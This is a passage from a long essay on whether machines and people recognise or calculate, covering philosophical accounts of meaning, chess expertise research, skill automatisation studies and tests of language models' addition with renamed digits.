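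This is much like Nelson's second claim, but in a working machine. *Notes on the distinction between character recognition machines and perceiving machines* (Jones and Taube, 1961) contrasts a machine that passively sorts inputs into predetermined categories with one that develops its own scheme of classification. The hospital network complicates this early distinction by doing some of each. Its engineers chose the two labels, but training produced the categories in the layers between.

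Critics of such networks cite *adversarial examples* as evidence that the networks never had the right abstractions. These are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, though the network's label changes. Buckner has replied that some of these alterations may involve patterns that do help to predict the label, even though people can't see them. If so, the network has formed abstractions that differ from ours. Either way, an abstraction that groups tumours together does not include the knowledge that tumours spread, so Buckner's case supports only part of what Millar means by having a concept.

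### What would make the label a mistake

If the network prints "tumour" for a harmless scar, the mistake may not be the network's, even though it seems obvious that it is. The word "tumour" means something to the doctors who read it. If the engineers changed the program to print "banana" for the same scans, the doctors would be confused, but the network would process each scan exactly as before, up to the final word.

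Fred Dretske argued in *Machines and the mental* (1985) that this problem affects machines very widely. He held that a machine's symbols must mean something to the machine itself, not just to its users, and that this meaning must affect what the machine does.

Looking inside the network for a better candidate than the printed word raises what philosophers call the problem of *misrepresentation*. Suppose an internal signal gets stronger whenever the scan contains a tumour, and also when it contains a certain kind of scar. We would like to say that the signal means "tumour" and is wrong about scars. But if a signal means whatever sets it off, this one means "tumour or scar" and is right every time. The system then can't be wrong about tumours, so it isn't representing them as tumours.

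In another paper, "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske used the example of bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets point them downwards, away from surface water, where the oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet held above the water can draw them up into the oxygen and kill them. We could say that their internal magnets misrepresented where the safe water was, or equally that the magnets correctly showed the direction of the magnetic field and following it happened to be fatal.

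Dretske thought that learning could settle such cases. If a system learns to act on an internal signal because the signal has occurred with a certain condition, then the signal's function is to indicate that condition, and it can fail to do so correctly. Training a network looks similar. The program strengthened the connections behind the tumour signal because this brought the output closer to the right label on scans with tumours. So there is some basis for saying that the signal is about tumours and that the network misclassifies scars.

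The basis is imperfect because the program compared the network's output with doctors' labels, not with the tumours themselves, so the signal may be about what doctors call a tumour. If every tumour in the training set came with the same scanner mark, training can't have favoured a signal for tumours over one for the mark. It is also doubtful that the signal means anything *to* the network, which has no use for the information and is no better off when it is right. A functionalist would reply that a signal's meaning depends on how the whole system produces and uses it, and that needing or wanting something is an extra requirement.

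### The history behind the signal

Ruth Millikan bases meaning on history in a different way. A heart's function is to pump blood, even if it is too diseased to do so, because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she extended this idea to representations. What a signal represents depends on what must be true for the systems that use it to do their job in the normal way. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for safety. The slap represents danger, even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger.

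Millikan therefore separates meaning from reliability, which Millar treats as essential to having an ability. A bad tumour detector's output could still be about tumours. The hospital network meets her requirement fairly easily, because engineers built it to find tumours and doctors use its output to decide who needs a biopsy. The output helps them do this properly only when it matches the patient's condition, so labelling a scar "tumour" is an error. If the engineers copy the weights onto a second computer, the copy gets its function from the original.

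However, her view has a strange consequence. If a burst of radiation scrambled a blank computer's memory and happened to leave it with exactly the hospital network's program and weights, the computer would give every scan the same label as the network does. But no one would have designed or trained it, and no earlier success would explain why it exists, so on Millikan's view nothing inside it would be about tumours until people started to use it. Donald Davidson made a similar point in 1987 with a being created by lightning in a swamp, a perfect physical copy of himself.

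Most functionalists would say that the two computers recognise tumours equally well or badly, because they work in the same way. Millikan's defenders would answer that the computers can't both misread a scar unless each is supposed to do something. The disagreement has little practical effect, since every network that hospitals use has a history of design and training.

Wittgenstein seems to have wanted a much richer history than this. In *Robots and Rule-following*, Diane Proudfoot says he was the first to argue that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history. On her reading, Turing was concerned only with behaviour, while Wittgenstein also emphasised history and environment. She concludes from Wittgenstein's account that most, and perhaps all, future AI systems will not reason, use language or possess concepts.

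The fluency of today's language models doesn't refute the argument, because using language in Wittgenstein's sense takes more than producing the right words. Proudfoot thinks her conclusion supports AI researchers who want to build high-performance information-processing systems rather than a thinking being. The hospital network would be an excellent example of such a system.

### Seeing the tumour

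Recognition may also require awareness. Phillips describes what he calls a natural picture of how we know things by perceiving them, in which a thing's conscious presence explains how we come to know about it. For example, a wine waiter knows that a bottle is corked because he can smell the taint. If this is right, the network recognises a tumour only if it is aware of the tumour, and nothing about a program that turns scans into two labels suggests awareness.

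Millar rejects this picture, though he still gives experience a role. He thinks a hallucination could be just like seeing a quetzal from the inside, so the experience alone can't explain why Ximena knows that the bird is there. Her ability must be part of the explanation. A functionalist can go further and say that the ability is the whole explanation. Some patients with brain damage give correct answers about things they say they can't see, which suggests that at least part of what we call recognition can happen without awareness. Nelson accepted that "raw feels", such as the feeling of pain, lay outside his theory, but he thought it could still explain takings.

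People may still want to reserve the word "recognise" for beings that are aware of something. In that case, no machine without experiences would recognise anything, including the hospital network, however accurate it became.

### Does a calculator calculate?

A pocket calculator has no experiences, yet hardly anyone objects to saying that it calculates. But Wittgenstein asked, "Does a calculating machine calculate?" (quoted in Lupacchini, 2026, *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*). In his original notes, he then imagines a calculating machine that came into existence by accident, and an animal that walks across its keys and makes it produce the product of 25 and 20.

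Wittgenstein answers that the signs of mathematics must also be "employed in mufti" (in civilian clothes). People use "500" to count chairs, pay wages and measure fields, and he thought these uses outside mathematics are what make a game with signs into mathematics. The accidental machine displays the shape "500" but has no part in these uses.

Like Searle, Stuart Shanker denies in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI* (1998) that a machine really follows rules, even ones as simple as those in Turing's analysis, because its parts only cause one another to move. Someone who multiplies 25 by 20, by contrast, can explain a step by pointing to the rule and can see when they have made a mistake.

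Lupacchini also quotes Wittgenstein's remark that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate", and Israel points out that Turing used "computer" only for a person doing a computation. So the ideas of machine calculation and machine recognition were both modelled on things people do, the first with pencil and paper and the second with their eyes.

Three common objections to saying that the hospital network recognises the tumour would, if sound, also rule out saying that it "only calculates". The first is that the network isn't aware of anything, but a calculator isn't aware of numbers either. The second is that the word "tumour" means something only to the doctors, but the numeral "56" means something only to the person using the calculator. Dretske accepted this consequence, and held that adding machines don't literally add and that we do the adding with them. The third is that the network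 has no place in human practices, but Wittgenstein's own example for this objection was a calculating machine.

The parallel between recognising and calculating is not exact, because "recognise" in the success sense implies knowledge and "calculate" does not. A student can calculate and get every answer wrong. So someone who objects only that the network doesn't know the patient has a tumour can consistently say that it calculates but does not recognise. But this compares a word for success with a word for a process. A calculator doesn't know that 7 × 8 is 56 either, so it has not found out the product, even if it has calculated it.

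A machine that manipulates marks is doing arithmetic only if the marks stand for numbers. This counts against the view, which one might hold, that calculating requires only correct symbol manipulation while recognising a tumour requires some contact with tumours. Wittgenstein and Dretske asked what makes the marks stand for numbers, and Saul Kripke later asked what makes it true that even a person is following one rule and not another. If we set these questions aside, we can say that a calculator calculates because it derives its answers by steps under a general rule. By an equally relaxed standard, a network recognises tumours if it labels scans by their likeness to earlier ones.

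A strict standard doesn't remove the difference between the two processes. Suppose the hospital has a second program, which takes a tumour's volume from two scans and works out how fast the tumour is growing. If the volume has gone from 100 to 400 cubic millimetres in 180 days, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is 90 days. Wittgenstein might deny that this program calculates, and Millar might deny that the network recognises. But the program uses a formula that applies to any two volumes, while the network may rely on the scan's resemblance to other scans. Doctors would still need to know which process a machine uses to understand how it could go wrong.

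## How do people recognise, and how do they calculate?

Much of psychologists' evidence about how people recognise and calculate comes from chess. A strong player often sees a good move as soon as a position appears, but may then spend several minutes working out what would happen after each reply. Ratings measure skill fairly precisely, and an experimenter can show a position for a few seconds and then hide it.

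### What chess masters see in a few seconds

The Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. Masters considered better moves than weaker players did, but not many more of them, and they didn't look much further ahead. In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), de Groot explains that he suspected masters perceive the board differently, and that he tested this in 1944.

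A colleague of de Groot's picked 16 positions from little-known games between masters. Four players looked at each position for 2 to 15 seconds, then reproduced it from memory. They were Max Euwe, a former world champion; de Groot himself; a former champion of Utrecht; and a weaker club player. De Groot gave one point for each piece on the right square, with adjustments for certain kinds of error. Over the 14 positions he counted, Euwe and de Groot each earned 93% of the possible points, the former Utrecht champion earned 68% and the club player earned 51%.

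In one case Euwe looked at 22 pieces for five seconds and placed all of them correctly. He said afterwards that he had seen the cramped black king and the pieces around it "as one whole". The Utrecht champion placed 17 of the pieces correctly but wrongly thought that the two sides had equal forces, and the difference mattered a great deal to who was winning.

Four players is a very small sample, especially when the experimenter is one of them. The experiment also doesn't rule out that masters simply have better memories. Chase and Simon (1973) addressed this in *Perception in Chess* by adding scrambled boards. A master, a good club player and a beginner each saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. With positions of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the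 pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner did with real positions.

Chase and Simon concluded that the master sees familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*, rather than single pieces. Short-term memory holds only a few items, but a player who remembers five chunks of four pieces each can remember 20 pieces. Chase and Simon used the players' pauses to help identify where one chunk ended and another began. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other tended to be neighbours, to share a colour or to defend one another. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were stock arrangements, such as a chain of pawns or a king protected by its pawns.

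The master also recognised the games that some of the positions came from, but this hardly helped. In a further test with nine positions, the master recognised four within a second, yet placed only slightly more of their pieces correctly (83%, against 79% for the other five). So the master's memory seems to have depended on familiar parts of the position and not on knowing the whole game.

Other results fit the theory less well. If everyone's short-term memory holds the same number of chunks, better players should remember bigger chunks but not more of them. But the master recalled an average of 7.7 chunks from middle-game positions and the beginner 5.3. Masters also have a small advantage on random boards. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* (Gobet and Simon, 2000) attributes this to the large number of chunks that masters know, a few of which will turn up by chance even when the pieces are scattered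 at random.

### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used chunks to explain intuition, which he described in 1992 as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". With practice, a chess player learns to associate patterns with moves. A certain arrangement of pawns in front of a king, for example, might suggest a bishop sacrifice. The player may have found this idea years earlier by slow analysis, but now thinks of it as soon as the pattern appears.

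He meant recognition in the process sense. The move that comes to mind often works in similar positions, but it may be a mistake in this one.

Chunks of three or four pieces seem too small to suggest a plan for the whole board. Fernand Gobet, a psychologist who worked with Simon, proposed that common chunks develop into larger structures called *templates*. A template has a fixed core, such as the pieces that nearly always stand on the same squares in a given opening, and slots for details that vary, such as a knight's position.

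Gobet and Chassy (2008), in *Expertise and Intuition*, describe a program called CHREST that learns chunks and templates by scanning positions from master chess games. In the program's simulated time, learning a new chunk takes eight seconds, but filling a slot in a template takes only a quarter of a second. If people are similar, this would explain how a master takes in most of a board in five seconds.

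CHREST recognises a chunk by running through a series of tests of which pieces stand where. A related program, CHUMP, chose its moves by recognition alone. When the chunks it found were linked to different moves, it picked one according to how many chunks were linked to each move and how often that move had occurred with them in training. It played badly, which shows that recognition of this sort is not enough for good chess. It did better in positions that called for general judgement than in those that called for looking ahead.

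### Zeroing in and counting out

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had drawn a similar contrast several years before Chase and Simon's study, in an attack on Simon's research. His RAND Corporation report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) discusses a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that one of the opponent's rooks is undefended, then reasons that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with his queen and take the rook. Dreyfus called this reasoning *counting out*. He called the earlier step, when the rook caught the player's attention, *zeroing in*.

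Simon and his colleagues thought of chess as a search through possible moves, kept manageable by heuristics. They could have said that zeroing in is also counting out, only fast and unconscious. Dreyfus answered this with a dilemma. If the unconscious counting is fast and accurate, why does the player stop at the rook and continue slowly and consciously, instead of waiting for the best move to come to mind? And if it isn't good enough, what does the player gain by doing the same counting consciously?

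Dreyfus believed that zeroing in depends on things at the edge of awareness. To someone who knows a house well, its front looks like part of a solid building, because they are dimly aware of the rooms behind it. In the same way, he thought, pieces all over the chessboard can make one corner look weak or promising to a player who hasn't considered them one by one.

The dilemma is a strong objection to the idea that players do one kind of search throughout, but a weaker one if the unconscious process is good at only a few things. A player has at most 16 pieces, so finding the undefended ones takes far less work than following thousands of lines of play, and a process could be good at the first and useless for the second. Dreyfus also cited an estimate that people consider far fewer than 100 positions when choosing a move, but checking whether a rook has a defender doesn't involve considering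 a new position.

Simon in effect accepted the contrast but rejected Dreyfus's conclusion. Chase and Simon agree that practice replaces slow, conscious deduction with fast, unconscious perception, and say that it is "no mistake of language" for a master to speak of seeing the right move. But they think that stored patterns explain this, and a computer can store and match patterns. Dreyfus's argument shows at most that zeroing in is not a search through moves. It could still be computation, since a program that compares a smudged letter with two templates computes without searching through moves.

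Gobet and Chassy point out how much the two men agreed on. Both thought that intuition is fast, takes years of practice and is mainly a matter of perception. They disagreed about whether it has parts. Dreyfus later argued, with his brother Stuart, that an expert stores a chess position as "an unanalyzable whole", whereas Simon thought that the expert builds it up from chunks. Gobet and Chassy side mostly with Simon, for three reasons:

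- Masters' eyes move from one part of the board to another during a five-second view, which suggests that they build up a picture gradually.
- Masters' small advantage on random boards is hard to explain if they grasp positions only as wholes, because a random board has no meaningful whole to grasp.
- The Dreyfus brothers reported that a strong player still played well while adding up numbers, but a larger, controlled experiment found that a demanding second task made players' moves substantially worse.

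Gobet and his colleagues agree with Dreyfus on one point, that strong players sometimes perceive the entire board as a unit. They think the mind assembles this unit from smaller ones, called chunks. CHREST, a computer model of this process, reproduces many details of masters' memory and eye movements. This is good evidence that such a process could work, but weaker evidence that people's minds work this way, and Gobet was judging a theory he had helped to create. Chess-playing neural networks, which can learn without being programmed to look for chunks, have since provided another kind of test of Dreyfus's ideas.

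Time pressure might show how much chess players rely on recognition and how much on calculation. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found that grandmasters made 5.02 serious blunders per 1,000 moves when they had about three minutes per move, and 6.85 when they had less than 30 seconds. They took this as a sign that looking ahead matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. In a reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet drew the opposite conclusion, because the players blundered only 36.5% more often with less than a sixth of the time.

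It is hard to say who is right, since neither side had predicted how large the increase should be. The count also leaves out small errors, which may decide more games between grandmasters than blunders do. Gobet's more important point is that, in Chase and Simon's theory, players recognise patterns in the positions they imagine while calculating, as well as in the one on the board. So someone who works out a line five moves deep may recognise something at each move.

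### From counting to remembering

In arithmetic, a person often moves from calculating to recognising. Young children add 4 and 3 by counting up from one of the numbers. Later they remember that the answer is 7.

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed an explanation of how this happens. Each time somebody solves a problem, their memory stores a separate record of it, called an *instance*. When the problem comes up again, the person starts the procedure and the retrieval of every stored instance at the same time, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. The time it takes to retrieve any one instance varies, so the more instances there are, the faster the fastest is likely to be, just as the lowest of 20 dice rolls is likely to be lower than the lowest of two. After enough practice, a memory always finishes first, and the person stops using the procedure.

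Logan tested adults on a kind of arithmetic they had never practised. They judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C and B + 3 = E were true, where the number says how far to move along the alphabet. At first they counted through the letters, and each extra step took about 400 to 500 milliseconds. They saw every problem 72 times over 12 sessions. By the end, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2, as we would expect if they were remembering the answers.

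The theory also predicts that the time taken falls with practice according to a power function, *a* + *bN*^−*c*, where *N* is the number of times the person has met the problem and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. For true equations with + 2, the best fit was 384 + 2,052*N*^−0.317 milliseconds. This gives about 2.4 seconds for the first attempt, 1.4 seconds for the tenth and 0.9 seconds for the seventy-second, so most of the improvement comes early.

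In a thirteenth session, the same people saw problems from the half of the alphabet they hadn't practised. They slowed down a lot, and each extra step again added about 400 milliseconds. Practice had taught them particular answers rather than making them faster at counting through letters, so they went back to counting for the new problems.

They had therefore learned something closer to lookup than to recognition. A chess master's chunks are more flexible, since they help with positions the master has never seen, though psychologists often use "retrieval" for both.

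Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, agrees with Logan that people switch from a procedure to memory, but denies that the two run in parallel until one produces an answer. He thinks people can complete only one act of retrieval at a time, so they must settle on either the procedure or the remembered answer near the start. He taught people an invented operation in which, for example, 4 # 17 is 31. They had to subtract 4 from 17 to get 13, add 1 to get 14, then add 14 to 17. By about the sixtieth time they saw a problem, they had switched completely to remembering its answer.

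Contrary to Logan's prediction, the overall improvement did not follow a power function. But when Rickard separated the times people worked out the answer from the times they remembered it, each set followed one. This is good evidence that people used two processes with different speeds during practice. Rickard's theory also treats each step of the procedure, such as 17 − 4 = 13, as a single act of memory. On that view, the calculation differs from remembering that 4 # 17 is 31 because it combines several retrievals in an order fixed by a rule.

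### Three dots and nine dots

People can tell how many dots are on a page in two ways that feel quite different. Most adults can see three dots at a glance, but have to count nine. Psychologists call seeing the number at a glance *subitising*, from the Latin for "immediately". According to *Different reaction times for subitizing, estimation, and texture*, each additional dot adds about 40 to 100 milliseconds to the reaction time up to four dots, and about 250 to 350 milliseconds after that.

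Response times alone don't establish a sharp boundary at four between subitising and counting, although the change in speed seems to show one. Balakrishnan and Ashby (1991) tested a standard model in which response times follow one straight line for small numbers and a steeper one for larger numbers. Neither this model nor its main rival fitted the data satisfactorily. Subitising and counting may still be different processes.

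It is also unclear whether subitising is a kind of recognition. George Mandler and Billie Jo Shebo suggested in 1982 that people recognise small numbers by their shapes, since two dots make a line and three usually make a triangle. This would be recognition in the process sense, like reading the six on a die. Another theory is that the visual system can keep track of about four objects at once, whatever shape they make. If so, people can see three dots at a glance without relying on a likeness to earlier cases or a general procedure for counting, and some fast answers are neither recognition nor calculation.

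### Recognising a plan and then testing it

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied decisions made under time pressure by interviewing experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. In about four fifths of the decisions he examined, the commanders had recognised the situation as a familiar type and taken the first workable action that came to mind. Klein had expected them to compare at least two options.

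Klein called this *recognition-primed decision making*. A commander who recognises the type of situation knows what to expect, which cues to watch, what to aim for and what usually works. If there is time and some doubt, the commander then imagines carrying out the plan, and changes it or moves on to the next one if it goes wrong.

In one of Klein's cases, a woman had fallen from a road bridge and was lying across the metal supports of a sign. The officer in charge considered a standard rescue harness, but when he imagined the crew fastening it, he saw that they would have to move her dangerously. He rejected a second device for similar reasons. Then he thought of a belt that firefighters wear on ladders, imagined sliding it under her and buckling it, and saw no problem. The crew tried it, but the belt was too big and she slipped out as they lifted her. Firefighters on a ladder below caught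 her.

The officer's first ideas came from experience with similar rescues. He then tested the plan step by step, with each step depending on the one before, which looks more like a chess player counting out moves. But this wasn't calculation in the strict sense, because no rule covers every rescue and what he imagined at each step presumably also came from experience. He left out the size of the belt, and following the steps in the right order could not have corrected this.

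An obvious weakness of this evidence is that commanders described their decisions after the event. They may have forgotten some of the options they considered, or never have been aware of them. Chess experiments give Klein some support. In 1995, he and his colleagues found that the first move players thought of was usually good enough. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman later examined whether such intuitions can be trusted.

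### Recognition in parts

Recognition may consist of more than one process. Mandler described seeing a man on a bus and being sure that you know him, without being able to say from where. You remember only later that he is the butcher from the supermarket. Many psychologists distinguish *familiarity*, the sense of having met something before, from *recollection*, which brings back details such as where and when.

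In 1991 Larry Jacoby devised a way to measure recollection and familiarity separately. Suppose people learn two lists of words and then take two tests. In the first test they should accept words from either list, and in the second only words from the second list. Someone who recollects that a word was on the first list will accept it in the first test and reject it in the second, but someone who merely finds it familiar may accept it in both.

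If people accept 70% of the first list's words in the first test and wrongly accept 30% in the second, the estimate for recollection is the difference, 40%. That leaves 60% of the words without recollection. The wrongly accepted 30% is half of that, so the estimate for familiarity is 50%. This arithmetic assumes that familiarity and recollection are independent, which some critics dispute.

Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory, can have poor recollection but largely normal familiarity. In 2007, Ben Bowles and colleagues described a patient with the reverse pattern after surgery that removed nearby tissue but spared the hippocampus. These opposite patterns are hard to explain if a single process produces both recollection and familiarity. However, some researchers still think that familiarity is just weak memory and recollection is strong memory,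 and that the patients have lost different amounts or kinds of information.

A person who can't identify a face may still respond physically to the correct name for it. People with *prosopagnosia* can see faces but can't tell whose they are, even those of close relatives. In 1984 Russell Bauer showed one such patient photographs of famous people and of the patient's family, and read out five names with each. The patient did no better than chance at choosing the right name. Bauer also measured how well the patient's skin conducted electricity, which rises slightly with sweat when a person responds emotionally. The correct name produced the largest response about 60% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

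Something like the opposite happens in *Capgras syndrome*, a rare delusion in which a patient may agree that a woman looks exactly like his wife but insist that she is an impostor. Hadyn Ellis and colleagues found in 1997 that five patients with the syndrome showed no greater skin response to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. This suggests that identifying a face and responding to it emotionally depend on partly separate routes in the brain, and that either can fail without the other.

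Bauer's patient is a difficult case for philosophers of recognition as well. Some part of him had matched the face to the right person too often for luck to explain. But he didn't know who it was, so on Dietz's view he did not recognise anyone. Atkins requires only a correct match that doesn't depend on luck, so on that view he might seem to have recognised the face. It would be more natural to say that something in his brain recognised it, in the process sense, and that he did not. If a person can contain a successful match without recognising anyone, the same may be true of a machine.

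### Two processes, a continuum or a mixture

The best evidence for two kinds of process comes from how the number of steps in a task affects the time people take. People who count through the alphabet to find an answer take longer for each extra letter, while people who remember the answer don't. When the letters are new, people again take longer for each extra letter. A single process that only gets faster with practice doesn't explain these results.

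Whole tasks usually combine recognition and calculation. A chess player notices a rook, works out a line of play and recognises something in each position along it. Even in Rickard's invented operation, people may recall the answer to each of the three sums. Chess should therefore not be classified as recognition, or arithmetic as calculation, and a single move by a grandmaster may involve both.

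A mixture of two methods can look like a continuum when researchers measure only averages. Suppose working out an answer takes 2.5 seconds and remembering it takes 0.9. If a person remembers none of the answers, then a quarter, a half, three quarters and finally all of them, the average time falls steadily from 2.5 to 2.1, 1.7, 1.3 and 0.9 seconds. This can happen even if every answer is either worked out or remembered, with nothing in between. The spectrum that Nadgir and colleagues propose for language models could likewise reflect how many steps are of each kind, rather than steps that are partly both.

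Recognition also varies in degree, since one position can resemble another more or less closely, and one memory can be stronger than another. But these differences don't gradually turn recognition into a calculation like long multiplication.

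## How can one tell from outside which of the two a system does?

Psychologists found from behaviour alone that people had stopped counting through the alphabet and begun to remember the answers. They changed the letters and timed the replies. Researchers can test a machine in much the same way, by giving it problems on which recognition and calculation should lead to different results. They often use addition, because the right answer is always certain and there are plenty of sums that nobody has written down.

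### A table and a method

The simplest way to add without calculating is to store every answer. A table of all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, which would fit in a short book. If each number can have up to 20 digits, it has 10^20 possible values, so the table would need 10^40 entries. Even a neural network with a trillion weights has only 10^12 numbers to store them in.

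The carrying method that children learn at school needs far less. A column has ten possible top digits, ten possible bottom digits and a carry of 0 or 1 from the column before, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 facts. Adding two 20-digit numbers takes 20 steps, and the same 200 facts work for numbers of any length.

Column addition, like long multiplication, still relies on memory. To add 68 and 57, a person remembers that 8 + 7 is 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1, then remembers that 6 + 5 is 11 and adds the 1 to get 12. The answer is 125. Only the order of the steps and the rule about carrying go beyond memory.

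*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a system that adds numbers by using a neural network for the addition facts and an ordinary program for the method. The small network reads an image of one column, with its two digits and the carry, and outputs their total. The program writes down the result and moves on to the next column. The network's addition table has 242 rows, one for each combination of two squares, which can each hold a digit or be blank, and a carry of 0 or 1. At each step the network does something much like a person remembering 8 + 7, but the system as a whole adds by calculating. Whether a system recognises or calculates can therefore differ between a part and the whole, and a test of final answers tests the whole.

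### Block's talking table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation by lookup alone. Its programmers write out every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks all make sense. When a judge types something, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those words and prints the next remark. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three remarks, and so on. The machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour.

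If Block is right, typed answers alone can never prove that a system isn't a table. A common objection is that such a table couldn't exist. With just 100 sensible choices for each of 50 remarks, it would hold 100^50 = 10^100 conversations, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Block accepted this, because his point was about what intelligence is. For someone testing a real machine, however, its limited size is very good evidence that it isn't using a table. For example, a program that fits on a computer and correctly adds most pairs of 20-digit numbers is not looking up the sums.

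If a system answers correctly on cases it has not stored, it is not relying only on a lookup table. It may still not be calculating, because recognition also works on new cases. Recognition is therefore much harder to rule out than a table.

### Are rules and likeness different things?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people sort things by rules or by similarity to remembered examples. In 1998, Ulrike Hahn and Nick Chater asked whether the two are distinct, and whether an experiment could tell them apart. They pointed out that both involve comparing a new case with something in memory. A rule is more general than the case, and the case must meet the rule's conditions exactly, as 798 meets the condition "ends in 8". A remembered example is as detailed as the new case and only has to match it in part. Hahn and Chater thought this difference was real, but that many experiments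 in the debate hadn't tested for it.

Emmanuel Pothos proposed in 2005 that the difference is one of degree. On his view, following a rule is judging similarity by only a few features. For example, someone who checks only the last digit of 798 to decide whether it is even is following a rule, while someone who finds 798 "less even" than 400 is also influenced by the 7 and the 9.

Pothos's idea works better for sorting than for adding. A person who adds 68 and 57 can't ignore any of the four digits, since each affects the answer. The process is a calculation because it combines them in a fixed order. The idea still suggests a way to test for a rule. The rule for addition makes some features of a problem irrelevant, such as which number comes first, so a tester can change one of these and see whether the answers get worse.

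### Five tests

The table compares what we should expect from a system that adds by carrying and from one that relies on a problem's similarity to familiar sums.

| Change to the problem | Carrying | Likeness to familiar sums |
|---|---|---|
| Longer numbers | Slightly more slips with each extra column | Sudden failure beyond familiar lengths |
| New symbols for the digits | The same steps, once the system has learned the symbols | Failure, because no sums in these symbols are familiar |
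| The two numbers swapped | The same answer | Possibly a different answer, if one order is more familiar |
| Rare numbers instead of common ones | No difference | More mistakes |
| More columns, with time measured | More time for each column | Little extra time for familiar sums |

Occasional slips lower accuracy gradually as sums get longer. A system that gets one column in 1,000 wrong will get about 98% of 20-digit sums right (0.999^20) and about 90% of 100-digit sums. A fall from 98% to zero between 20 and 25 digits would need another explanation.

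In 2024, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues compared how GPT-4, a language model from 2023, handles common and rare cases. They asked it to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted along the alphabet. It correctly decoded 51% of the messages that were likely sentences but only 13% of those that were unlikely ones, though the steps are the same for both.

Misleading cases can reveal even more than rare ones. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares sums in which a carry runs through every column with sums whose digits only suggest a long run of carries. Three saved versions of a language model got 96.8% to 100% of the sums with real runs right, but only 65.6% to 73.8% of the misleading ones. Somebody who worked through the columns would have no special trouble with the misleading sums. The real runs may have been easy because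 their answers are regular, as in 9,999 + 1.

Response time is harder to use as evidence with language models, because every forward pass goes through the same number of layers. The nearest equivalent to thinking for longer is writing more tokens before the answer. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports models using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. A system that had stored the answer would not need those tokens, but their number doesn't show that they produced the answer.

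Errors can be measured instead of time, since a process with more steps has more chances to go wrong. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* estimates the work in a multiplication by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of nonzero digits, so 347 × 86 scores 25 and 300 × 86 scores 15. Accuracy fell steeply as the score rose, and was often close to zero above 100. The score helped to predict accuracy whether the problem came in numerals, number words, images or speech. We would expect this if the models worked through steps, but high-scoring problems are also rarer in the text models learn from.

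### New symbols for the digits

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 leading language models on addition in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, using numbers up to 2^64 (20 digits). In some problems letters replaced the digits, with u for 0, d for 1, a for 2 and so on, so that 1996 + 126 = 2122 became dcce + dae = adaa. The prompt listed the sum of each pair of letters, described the carrying method and gave two worked examples, which in principle was all the models needed.

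Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% of the ordinary sums right and 7.5% of the lettered ones. Yan and colleagues' full results include higher scores on the lettered sums, among them GPT-4o (9.6%), DeepSeek-V3 (16.1%) and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons at length before answering (56.0%), although their summary gives 7.5% as the upper limit. Every model they tested on both kinds of sum did far worse on the lettered ones.

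Some of these failures may come from misreading the symbols rather than adding them wrongly. A language model receives text as tokens, so "dcce" may reach it in pieces of more than one letter. But this can't be the whole explanation. When the new symbols were ordinary digits standing for other digits, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, still got only 1.3% of sums of one to three digits right.

Yan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B further. Training on ordinary digits raised its score on ordinary sums from 83% to 97%, but it then got none of the lettered sums right. Training on letters raised its score on lettered sums from under 1% to 31%, but its score on ordinary sums fell to zero. That fall might only mean that the model had learned to answer in letters. The failure on lettered sums after training on digits is harder to dismiss, because a model that had become better at carrying should have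 been able to use some of that skill on lettered sums.

A different way of renaming digits gave much better scores. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave four models sums of three to five digits with a key to the symbols, and let them translate the symbols back into digits before adding. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, the models got 94% to 100% right. The shorter numbers must account for some of the difference from Yan and colleagues' results, but translation may also account for some, because it turns an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one.

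De Leeuw and colleagues then chose words as symbols so that the sum spelled out a question. For example, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model r1 now got only 40% of such sums right. GPT-4o always gave a number, never "Paris", so it had recognised that the task was a sum and still added wrongly. The meaning of the words affected the answer even though it is irrelevant to the addition. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 still got 94% right, so not all the models had this weakness.

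### Swapped numbers and stated rules

Yan and colleagues tested whether swapping the order of two numbers affected models' addition. Some small models, with seven or eight billion weights, got A + B right but B + A wrong in about a fifth of 50,000 pairs, which looks damning at first.

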